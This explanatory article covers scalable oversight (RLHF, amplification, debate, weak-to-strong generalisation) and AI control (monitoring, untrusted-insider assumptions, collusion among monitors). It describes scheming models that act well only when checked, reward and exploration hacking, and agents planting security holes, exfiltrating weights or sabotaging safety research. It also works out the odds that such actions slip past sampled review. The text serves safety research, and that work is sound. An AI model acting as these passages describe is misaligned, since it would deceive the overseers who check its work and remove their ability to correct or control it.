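# Scalable oversight and AI control: two ways to supervise models more capable than their overseers

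## Why a capable model is hard to supervise

Scalable oversight and AI control are two AI safety research programmes on how to supervise AI models, chiefly large language models, that may be better at a task than whoever checks their work. Scalable oversight aims to improve the checking, so that people can judge a model's work accurately even when the model would do the task better than they could alone. AI control aims to keep a model's deployment safe even if the model is trying to cause harm.

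The *overseer* is the person, weaker model, or combination of the two that judges the model's work. The *capability gap* is how much better the supervised model is than its overseer at a given task. The gap varies by task. For example, a model can be much better than an engineer at tracing a bug through unfamiliar code but much worse at deciding whether the bug is worth fixing.

The running example in everything that follows is an AI company that gives a job to an AI agent, a language model that can run code and use other tools over many steps. The agent works for some hours and returns with a change to the company's code or a research report. Someone must then decide whether to accept it. For code, a reply under the online essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* divides this decision into judging how good the change is and judging whether it is actively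 harmful, for instance because it adds a security hole.

### Training on human ratings

Developers also use judgements like the reviewer's to train the model. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which doesn't by itself make it follow instructions. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still describes as a cornerstone of this later stage of training.

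*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored highly with the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts and no new human ratings.

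The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to those of the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of the parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. But these results, like the training, are based on what raters approve of.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure mathematically in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The final step looks for the model parameters that maximise the expected value of r̂(x), the reward model's score for an output x, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from some reference behaviour. The actual quality of x affects this step only through the people whose ratings trained r̂. If the raters consistently overlook some kind of error, training does not discourage it, and if they consistently like something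 bad, training produces more of it. Unlike these shared blind spots, careless slips tend to average out over thousands of comparisons, so they do less harm.

Such blind spots occur even in fairly modest tasks. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors. They also describe a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using ratings from people who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. Nobody had designed the hand to deceive anyone, but the ratings rewarded the appearance of grasping.

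Readers often can't know how reliable the ratings are in general. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most major papers on the method omit any statistic on how much the raters agreed.

RLHF can produce a model that is better than its raters, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Supervision becomes harder when raters struggle to recognise good work too. A contractor can tell which of two recipes is clearer, but may not be able to tell whether a 3,000-line change to a company's training code is sound, or whether a report's statistics support its conclusion. Raters who can't tell are mostly rating how convincing the work looks.

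### Two ways for supervision to fail

Suppose the agent's research report claims that a new training method makes models more honest. The analysis contains a flaw, the reviewer misses it, and the company adopts the method. The first failure is that the overseer cannot tell bad work from good, which can happen even if the model didn't intend to mislead anyone. If the company also trains the model on the reviewer's verdict, the model learns to write more reports like that one.

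An overseer might fail to spot a flaw for two different reasons. There may be flaws that no person could find, even with unlimited time and money, and there are certainly flaws that would take a person three days to find when they have only twenty minutes. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* treats the shortage of time as the more central case. A company has to set a budget of human labour per action, and that budget will be a minute fraction of what the whole project costs. For models not much smarter than people, the essay argues that it is implausible that a dangerous action would escape notice if the project's entire budget were spent examining it, but quite plausible that it would escape notice in a review of ordinary length.

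In the second failure, the overseer could recognize bad behavior, but the model behaves well only where it is checked. Suppose a reviewer never makes a mistake but has time to read only one code change in twenty. If the agent plants a security hole in one change, chosen at random, it has a 95% chance of getting through. If the agent plants holes in ten changes, there is still a 60% chance that the reviewer reads none of them. If it can predict which changes the reviewer will read, it can always avoid being caught. A better reviewer would not change these probabilities, because this one already makes no mistakes.

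A *scheming* model deliberately behaves well when checked so that it can pursue other goals when unchecked. A model can also behave well when checked and fail elsewhere without scheming. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that a limited amount of expensive oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but may leave rare failures that do significant harm, particularly in situations unlike the system's training. However, a scheming agent tends to misbehave where nobody is looking, while an agent that goes wrong by accident in unfamiliar code has no particular tendency to do so. An estimate of a scheming agent's behaviour based on checked work could therefore make it seem much safer than it is.

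Scalable oversight starts from the first failure and control from the second. MAIA's *Week 5*, a syllabus from an AI safety group at MIT, accordingly presents them as answers that make "progressively more pessimistic assumptions about the model". The two approaches overlap, however. Work on scalable oversight also considers models that mislead their overseers on purpose, and a control measure that flags a suspicious code change achieves little if nobody can then tell whether the change is sabotage.

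### Where the two terms come from

The phrase "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), whose abstract uses "scalable supervision" for the same problem. The paper describes an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. No one can spend those hours on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot can then do well on those checks while doing badly on the real objective, for example by pushing the mess under a rug. In this version of the problem, the designers know how to evaluate the work properly, but doing so takes too long to do often.

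*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) moved the emphasis from cost to ability. It defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills relevant to a task, including cases where the model has important knowledge that its overseers lack. Proposals such as debate, in which two models argue opposing sides before a less capable judge, mainly address the problem in this later sense. Both senses remain in use. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the problem both to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and to the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour at all.

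"AI control" in the sense used here is newer. It comes from *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Sachan and Roger, 2023). That paper aimed to find protocols that hold up even when an untrustworthy language model is intentionally trying to subvert them, according to the summary in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

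### How much work people no longer read closely

Ten years after the cleaning robot thought experiment of 2016, the largest AI companies routinely use agents that submit code, and they have begun to publish figures on their use.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. These are the company's own numbers, and Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Line counts are still a reasonable measure of the work of supervision, because a reviewer has to read every line whether or not it was worth writing. Anthropic also predicts that human review will become the bottleneck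 in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude generates it.

In September Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is also self-reported. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and instances of Claude then rated how far AI had automated them. The precise percentage therefore deserves some scepticism. The definition of "leads" is more telling than the percentage. It means that the model does most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve.

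Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported from the company's figures that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated *monitor*, a model or other program that reviews another model's actions and raises alerts, checks every action. Another monitoring system reviews transcripts afterward and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic's engineers also look at what their own agents produce, so people review more than those 50 transcripts, but the overseer is now usually another model.

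A model can be more capable than its overseer before it surpasses human experts. A company that wants to check everything needs a cheap checker, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that cheap AI judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. The company can therefore create a capability gap by saving money on oversight, even when its best people could have judged the work correctly.

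Evidence from outside the companies is thinner. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Comments are a crude measure of review, since a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong may leave none. But the decline fits what researchers say about their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They conclude that volume alone threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before models produce work that experts can't understand, and the 2026 figures seem to support this.

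### Low and high stakes

An unread code change can do much more damage in some deployments than in others. A deployment is *low-stakes* if a few bad actions can do only a little damage, and *high-stakes* if a few, perhaps even one, can do a great deal.

Amodei and colleagues make much the same point, without using these terms, when they discuss how a machine can safely try out new behaviour. A mistake in an Atari game can do only limited harm, whereas a robot helicopter can crash. Yet a quadcopter flying well above the ground can experiment fairly safely, because a person has time to take over. The stakes change with altitude even though the machine and its software stay the same. Likewise, a company can use the same agent where the stakes are low or where they are high. If the agent drafts a research report, and colleagues will repeat the experiment before anything depends on it, one bad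 report wastes a few days. If the agent can change the system that protects the company's passwords, one bad change may be enough to allow a theft that nobody can undo.

In a low-stakes setting, the average quality of the work matters more than any single action. A reviewer can read a sample, and the developers can retrain the model if the sample looks bad, with little harm done in the meantime. This works only if the reviewer can recognise bad work. A flaw the reviewer can't see goes uncorrected and keeps recurring, and a setting that is low-stakes because a few bad actions do little harm can still be harmed by a large number of them.

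In a high-stakes setting, it is not enough for a model to behave well on average. An agent could do honest work on 9,999 code changes and use the 10,000th to copy the company's model to an outside server. A reviewer who correctly judged a random hundred of the 10,000 changes would have a 99% chance of missing the harmful one.

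## The case for strengthening the overseer

Training reinforces whatever the raters reward. Researchers who work on scalable oversight therefore conclude that training can steer a model towards good behaviour only if raters reward good behaviour more than bad behaviour that looks good. This has to stay true as models improve. A reviewer who was hard to fool last year may be easy to fool this year because the new model makes new kinds of mistakes.

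An Atari experiment shows the risk of training an agent against a judge that has stopped learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces results in which researchers trained a reward model from human feedback, froze it, and then trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores for the agent kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed. The researchers could see the collapse because Atari games, unlike research reports, have a built-in score.

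Developers can keep updating the reward model while the agent trains, so that people penalise each trick as it appears. They still have to recognise the trick, and penalties can backfire. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. (Nor can a penalty reach behaviour that a model avoids showing in training, which is known as exploration hacking.)

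Replacing the human judge with an automatic one doesn't remove the difficulty. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists cases in which model judges rewarded answers containing only punctuation, and warns that a model trained against such a judge can learn to make wrong answers more convincing but no more accurate. Developers can't easily do without a judge either. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that nearly every task has some part that no program can score, and that for open-ended research this part is almost the whole task.

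The proposal is to make the judge better. It assumes, as Leike and colleagues state openly, that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take a computer a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed trip by tracing it on the map. The assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, since checking "yes, this code is safe" takes as much work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues reply that the reviewer can also demand an explanation, and that explanations are usually easier to check than to produce.

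### Splitting the task

*Amplification* gives the overseer copies of the model as assistants. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the overseer H and the model X, and write Amplify^H(X) for the team of H and several copies of X. When a question is too big for H to answer alone, H asks the copies a few smaller questions that would help, then combines their answers into one. The developers train X to predict the team's final answer without going through the smaller questions.

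At the start, the model X answers at random, so the team of X and the human H is no better than H alone. X first learns to copy the simple answers that H can give unaided. H then combines those answers into slightly harder ones, X learns these as well, and the process repeats, so X always learns from a team slightly better than itself. If all goes well, the final model approximates what a very large team of copies of H would have concluded.

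The paper's example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. Nobody can wait ten years to see which works better, so H asks about usefulness, cost and risks. The question about usefulness splits further, for instance into which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. H still has to decide how to weigh cost against reliability, and X is supposed to learn those value judgements along with the facts.

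A reviewer could treat a 3,000-line code change in the same way, with one copy of the model reading each file and another checking the tests. This could miss a security hole that arises from the way two files interact, because each file may look fine on its own and the reviewer has to think to ask about the interaction. But Christiano and colleagues need only a modest improvement over a single copy. If ten copies coordinated by a person do 10% better than one, the model can learn from something better than itself.

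"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tested the idea on five toy problems. In one, the model sees a rule σ for shuffling 64 items and must work out where item x ends up after k shuffles. The question can be split because σ^{2k}(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)), so the model can find the result of 32 shuffles by finding the result of 16 and then applying 16 more. The model learned all five problems almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. But a short hand-written program did the splitting. The experiment therefore shows that training can be stable and efficient, and leaves open whether people can split up the tasks a company cares about, as the paper acknowledges.

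### Assistants and critics

Amplification, at least in this form, trains the model to copy an answer. *Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues propose, instead uses assistants to help a user score the model's own answer. The user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task narrow enough to judge unaided. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of A₂, which learns a harder task. In general, A_{k−1} helps the user judge A_k.

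One of their examples is similar to the running example. To train an agent that runs experiments and writes papers, the developers first train another agent to review papers. It checks whether the experiments were done properly, whether the text reflects the results, and whether any of the work is new. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing a brilliant one, and peer reviewers do it all the time.

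The list of things to review has to be complete. If nobody rates whether a paper's results would replicate, the agent can neglect this, and probably will if doing so helps the paper score well on novelty. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list and another look for what is missing.

Looking for what is missing is a form of *critique*, in which a model points out flaws in a piece of work, possibly its own. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) places critique in a ranking of tasks by difficulty. People can do the easiest tasks themselves. With harder tasks, they can't do the work but can judge the result. With tasks that are harder still, they can't judge the result unaided but can recognise a flaw once somebody has pointed it out.

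A critic saves the reviewer most of the work of searching for flaws. If it reports that the two models in an honesty experiment answered different sets of questions, the reviewer can go straight to the file that lists the questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes described problems that didn't exist. A reviewer who believes every criticism will reject good work, so it would help if something could answer the critic.

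### Debate

In debate, two agents, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns replying to each other in short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent to win as often as it can.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which would switch the judge's choice to Alaska. But Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate should end when the losing side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

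Alice named Alaska and Bob found something better, but she can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because under these rules changing an answer counts as losing. The rule keeps the debate short and rewards an agent for opening with an answer it can defend to the end, though it seems harsh, since people in a normal discussion learn from each other. Neither agent has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer if both think it is right.

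The comparison with Go explains why a weak judge might be enough. If AlphaZero, which plays far better than any person, recommends a move, a beginner can't tell whether the move is good. But the beginner can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best countermove, then ask the first copy for its reply, and so on until the game ends. The beginner then needs to know only the rules to count the score. The result of this single game is evidence about whether the original move was good.

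All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Theorists have proved favourable results for idealised judges. In the debates that *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) analyses, for example, the side arguing for the correct answer always has the larger expected payoff. The claim fails when an argument is obfuscated, meaning that it has a flaw neither side can feasibly find.

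### One path through 729

Suppose Alice defends the agent's report on honesty training and Bob attacks it. They speak in turn for six steps, three each, and at every step the speaker has three possible replies. Bob could begin with the choice of questions, the statistics or the comparison model, and each of these opens up three replies for Alice. The number of ways in which the debate can end is

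3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁶ = 729.

A full examination of the report would have to cover all 729 end points. One debate contains six statements and reaches one end point.

Each end point can be given a value of 1 if the judge would side with Alice there, and 0 if the judge would side with Bob. The values of earlier positions can then be worked out backwards from the end. A position where Bob speaks next is worth the lowest of the three values that follow it, because Bob will choose a 0 if he can get one. A position where Alice speaks next is worth the highest of the three. The value of the starting position is the verdict of the full examination, and it is 1 only if Alice has a good answer to everything that Bob might say. If both of them always choose their best reply, their single path ends on the same value, which is how one end point can be informative about the others.

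It matters a great deal that both debaters always choose their best reply. Suppose Alice has settled in advance how she will answer each of Bob's moves. Only Bob's choices then vary, so 3³ = 27 possible debates remain. If her case is unsound, Bob wins at least one of them. Suppose he wins exactly one. If he picked his replies at random, he would find it about 4% of the time, and the judge would learn almost nothing from his defeat. A strong Bob would find it every time, so if he lost, the judge would have good reason to think that no winning debate existed. This is why Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be evenly matched, and suggest training a single network to play both sides.

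The backwards calculation relies on the judge's opinion for the value at each end point, and that opinion may be wrong. If the judge would get 1% of the 729 end points wrong, there are about seven bad ones, and whichever debater benefits from them has an incentive to steer towards them. Strong debaters therefore exploit the judge's mistakes as well as expose flaws in the report. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about people who judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They hope that training, clearer instructions or a vote among several judges would help.

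Amplification and debate are closely related and differ mainly in who chooses what to examine. In amplification the person has to think of the useful question, while in debate the opponent wins by finding it. This gives debate an advantage when there are far more possible questions than a person could consider. But a debate judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters picked, which may be a poor guide to the whole when several weak pieces of evidence have to be weighed together. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate and recursive reward modelling for agents in commercial use, which seems right given how different their demands on the judge are.

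### Leaving the overseer weak

*Weak-to-strong generalization* takes nearly the opposite approach. It leaves the overseer's judgements flawed and tries to make the strong model learn the right thing from them anyway. Ansh's *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. Researchers hope that the strong model can already do the task well and that imperfect labels can bring out this ability, perhaps with a small change to the training objective.

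Suppose a reviewer labels a thousand code changes as safe or unsafe and gets a hundred of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, the real difference between safe and unsafe code may be easier to learn than the list of mistakes, and a strong model trained on the labels could end up more accurate than the reviewer. But suppose instead that all hundred mislabeled changes contain the same kind of security hole, which the reviewer doesn't know about. Then the rule "safe means that this reviewer would approve it" fits the labels perfectly. Weak-to-strong methods have to get the model to learn the true rule even though it fits the labels less well.

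Ansh argues that researchers should treat the two approaches as one field and combine them. For instance, a rater could read a model's criticisms of two answers, choose between the answers, and record how confident the choice was. Developers would then train only on the confident choices. The criticisms strengthen the overseer, and dropping the doubtful labels makes it easier for the model being trained to learn the right thing from the rest.

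He is less sure that weak-to-strong methods would work on a scheming model, which may understand what its overseers want and still choose to do something else. A better overseer has some chance of noticing when it does.

### A budget for each action

Debate and critique can also help with work that people could understand but have no time to examine. Buck Shlegeris's *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) treats this shortage of time as the more central case. On this view, the purpose of debate or critique is to get more accuracy from each hour of human work.

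Reviewers may have very little time for each change. At a hypothetical company, ten reviewers each read code for 30 hours a week, and AI agents submit 9,000 changes a week. Divided evenly, the reviewers' 300 hours allow two minutes per change. If a proper review takes an hour, they can review only 300 changes and must let the other 8,700 through unread. If a critic that points to suspicious lines cuts a proper review to ten minutes, the same reviewers can check 1,800 changes, six times as many, though most changes still go unread.

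Shlegeris separates two ways oversight can be too slow. *Throughput* is how many judgements of a given quality the budget will buy. *Latency* is how long each judgement takes to arrive. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput, but if each review takes three days of reading and testing, the company still waits three days for every verdict. Latency matters when an agent needs approval before a risky step, because the agent sits idle while it waits. It also matters in online training, where developers keep training a model on its own outputs while it is in use, because late verdicts make the training less effective.

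Shlegeris suggests that larger models may learn more from each label. If so, a company limited by cost might do better to train on 300 careful reviews than on 9,000 cheap, hasty ones. Researchers can measure how much a model learns per label, and the result affects how much help an overseer needs.

Irving and colleagues also suggest saving time by having people judge some of the debates and training a model to predict their verdicts on the rest. This takes less human work, but the model is the same kind of learned judge that the Atari agent exploited. People would therefore have to keep judging new debates and checking that the model's predictions still match their verdicts.

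### Using AI to check AI

Critics of the whole programme object that it is circular. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which developers call a system safe because the assistant that helped check it was safe, when nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant. The essay compares this to a proof by induction with no base case.

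Leike and colleagues use the same comparison in favour of their method. Their base case is A₁, whose task is simple enough for a person to judge without help. The step from each agent to the next is harder, and they call it an open question whether small errors in one agent cause larger errors in its successor. Errors can add up quickly. If a question splits in two at each of six levels, it ends up as 64 small pieces. If the model gets each piece right 99% of the time, any one mistake spoils the final answer, and nobody catches any, then the final answer is right only about 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). In practice, people and other agents may catch some errors along the way, but the method needs something that removes errors faster than the levels add them.

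Another reply is that the objection applies much more strongly to some kinds of help than to others. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking whether the judge verifies a critique or simply accepts it as testimony. If a critic claims that line 40 of a script sorts the questions by difficulty before dividing them up, the reviewer can read line 40, so the critic's trustworthiness doesn't matter and the oversight isn't circular. With a summary of a hundred-page log, the reviewer can confirm what the summary mentions but would have to read the log to find out what it leaves out. Debate looks fairly good by this standard because each side has a reason to report what the other left out.

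Developers can also train assistants on questions whose answers they already know. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a planned assistant that would learn from many oversight tasks with verified answers. It would answer questions about another model's behaviour, such as whether that model is solving a task or gaming the test. This training would supply a real base case, but it would not prove that the assistant is equally reliable on questions whose answers nobody knows, where people need it most.

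The essay that raised the objection also proposes deploying a system only if unaided people and people with AI assistance both judge it to be safe. The unaided judgment avoids the circularity because it doesn't rely on AI. But it will be weakest on the work that is hardest to judge, so for very capable models the decision would depend mostly on the assisted judgment.

Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, would start the chain while people can still judge the work. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he doesn't think anyone is ready to align models smarter than people. His "much easier" goal is a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. This reduces the circularity of relying on AI to align AI, but somebody still has to establish that the model can be trusted.

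### Does it mainly make models more capable?

Better supervision lets developers train models to do new things, so it is reasonable to ask whether work on it counts as safety research. The field's pioneers were open about this gain in capability. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for wanting to train models on tasks that people can't judge, and the first is that the models could then perform new tasks.

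*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chat models that rank high on general capability also rank high on tests associated with safety. It gave each of 26 models a general capability score based on 12 standard benchmarks. Two datasets common in scalable oversight experiments correlated strongly with this score, at 77.7% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.8% for QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The paper concludes that many methods developed on these datasets are repackaged ways of improving general capability.

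The correlations are convincing, but they are about models answering the questions alone. An oversight experiment uses the same questions to test whether a weak judge gets closer to the truth with help than without it, so a dataset that is an ordinary exam for the model can still be a sensible test of the judge. Ren and colleagues are right, however, that a higher score on GPQA is no evidence of safer supervision. The relevant measure is how much the judge gains from the help when the models stay the same.

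One commenter on *Quick thoughts* argues that AI companies will find training signals better than human ones without help from the safety community, because they will need them to make money. Another replies that the main danger comes from building more capable models at all. If companies build them anyway, and can train them only on results that are easy to measure, they will get systems that are very good at manipulating measurements.

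The second argument seems stronger in 2026 than it did at the time of this exchange. Agents already write most of the code that Anthropic merges, so holding back oversight research would mostly mean that people check this code less well, not that they write it themselves. The first commenter may still be right that companies would pay for much of this research. A safety researcher with limited time should probably prefer the parts that companies have less reason to fund, such as finding out when a judge feels well informed but is being misled.

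## The case for control, and how its assumptions differ

A good reviewer can confirm that an agent's work is sound but can't tell what motivated it. An agent that wants to help and a scheming agent that expects a check may hand in the same code. Researchers who work on control argue that because nobody can yet verify a model's motives, a company should assume the worst about them. It should then ask whether the restrictions on the model, the monitoring of its actions and the people who respond to alerts would still prevent a catastrophe.

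Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, published in January 2024, describes two lines of defence. Alignment, as the paper uses the term, means making sure that models aren't scheming, and control means making sure that they can't get past the safety measures even if they are. A scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both defences fail.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent is scheming, and a 5% chance that a scheming agent would cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The risk from scheming is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%. Halving either number would halve the risk. Redwood, the safety organisation that introduced control in this sense, argues that companies can currently do much more to reduce the second number. It wanted control to receive at least roughly as much investment as alignment, partly because control needs no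 fundamental breakthrough.

### Testing what a model can do

An honest agent would pass a hundred tests of its honesty, but so would a scheming agent that recognised them as tests. If both are equally likely to pass, the results don't change the company's 20% estimate. In 2024, the only way Redwood knew to rule out scheming with confidence was to show that a model wasn't capable enough to scheme. Redwood judged that GPT-4 wasn't, but this argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

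Whether the agent *could* copy the company's model to an outside server depends on its abilities and the safeguards around it, whatever it wants. Companies can investigate this with adversarial testing, in which people try to show that a hostile model could cause harm despite the safeguards. Redwood Research's *AI Control* adds that trustworthiness will become harder to verify as models get better at recognising tests, which makes it more important to limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do.

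Redwood compares control to how companies guard against their own staff. A company that is serious about security assumes that a few employees may have been bribed or blackmailed, and arranges the work so that those few can't do much harm, rather than trying to prove that everyone is loyal. For example, if two people must approve every change to the password system, one dishonest employee can't change it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise treats the model as an untrusted insider. It predicts that AI systems will have narrower jobs than human employees, so a company can restrict their access more finely. An engineer may need access to most of the codebase over a year, whereas an agent fixing one bug may need a single folder for an hour.

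Jan Leike doubts that a company can know how much protection it has. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, he argues that testers may not think of a strategy that the model would use, or may not get the model to try its hardest, so weak safeguards could pass the test. He still favours monitors, because they are cheap and have "basically no downside". He objects to relying on control to justify using a model that the company would otherwise consider too risky.

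Redwood concedes much of this. If testing put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood would guess that the true figure was more like 5% to 20%, because the testing may have gone wrong. With a 20% chance of scheming, the overall risk would be 1% to 4%, compared with 0.2% if the test result were taken literally. A company in this position has probably made itself safer, but it has much less evidence of safety than its test results suggest.

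### What has to be true for control to work

Control requires a model that is not far more capable than its overseers. The safeguards depend on how well a company's *trusted labour*, Redwood's term for the people and weaker models the company can rely on, can recognise and stop harmful actions. For example, requiring review gives very little protection if an agent writes code that no trusted reviewer can follow.

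The monitors must also not collude with the model they check. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. But if both are copies of the agent they are checking, and all three are scheming, the monitors can let through any harmful action the agent takes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore states that any argument for safety based on control should hold up even if the monitors are misaligned too. A company can reduce this danger by using an older, weaker model as the monitor, since a weaker model is less likely to be capable of scheming, but it is also more likely to miss a subtle attack.

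A company also needs a complete list of the harms it wants to prevent. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives four main ones for agents inside an AI company:

- copying the weights, the numbers that make up a model, to somewhere outside the company;
- leaking other secrets;
- running copies of a model inside the company without permission;
- sabotaging safety research.

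This list is sensible, but evidence that an agent can't steal the weights doesn't show whether it can mislead the managers who decide what to build next. Alignment doesn't depend on such a list in the same way, because a model with no goal of causing harm won't search for harms that the list omits.

Finally, someone has to act on what the checks find. Redwood counts catching a scheming model before it causes a catastrophe as a success, because the company would then have clear evidence of a serious problem and would be much more likely to shut the model down until it had a credible solution. This seems plausible, but testing the model can't confirm it, because it is a prediction about how managers would act under commercial pressure.

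### A limited range of capability

People worried about AI takeover had often rejected control because they expected defences against an ever more capable adversary to fail eventually. According to Redwood, machine-learning researchers who were new to the worry tended to suggest something like control, but ignored that many powerful models might work together to avoid detection. Redwood agrees that those proposals would have failed.

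It also agrees that its own proposals would eventually fail. Trusted people and weaker models can improve only so far, and at some level of capability the safeguards either stop working or cost too much to use. UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* reaches the same conclusion and expects human auditors to be the weak point without further scientific progress. Redwood also expects that models will eventually become too powerful for anyone to test reliably whether the safeguards work. If that happens before the safeguards fail, a company may not notice when they do.

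Redwood Research replies that control is meant for a limited range of models, those capable enough to be dangerous but weak enough for available safeguards to hold. Its *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* argues that developers will build models in this range before they build strongly superintelligent ones, and that these models will be very dangerous, controllable and extremely useful at the same time.

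The reply depends on progress being gradual enough for developers to build such models along the way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that capability won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into it. But it allows that progress may be very fast in calendar time, especially if AI systems do much of the research. A company could therefore pass through the whole range quickly.

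In 2025 UK AISI described the safeguards at leading developers as minimal, perhaps adequate for the models of the time but unlikely to contain future ones. Some companies have since expanded their monitoring, and Anthropic now runs automated checks on every agent action, but models have also become more capable.

### Buying time for alignment research

A limited range could still be very valuable if a company uses the models within it to prepare for the models beyond it. Redwood calls a model that could do this "transformatively useful". The hope is that such models would greatly speed up safety research while the safeguards stopped them from doing serious harm. Leike describes one version, in which a controlled model helps find better control techniques, the company uses those techniques to get more trustworthy research from its models, and that research eventually leads to aligned models.

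"Buying time" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the main gain is research labour done before much stronger models arrive. Control doesn't by itself slow anyone down, but it could add calendar time if a company catches a model scheming and decides to stop.

The plan fails if the model sabotages the research. UK AISI wants work on preventing systematic sabotage because it would hinder the search for stronger safety techniques. Safety research may also be easier to sabotage than work on making models more capable. A commenter on John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) suggests that capability research has clearer measures of success, which make deliberately poor work harder to hide.

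Wentworth objects that sabotage is mostly the wrong thing to worry about. In his simplified picture, developers first build a roughly human-level model and later a superintelligent one, and most of the danger comes from the later one. He thinks the most likely disaster begins with an early model that isn't scheming. The developers ask it how to align a superintelligence, and it produces "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance. They can't safely test the answer, so they believe it and build a superintelligence that they can't align.

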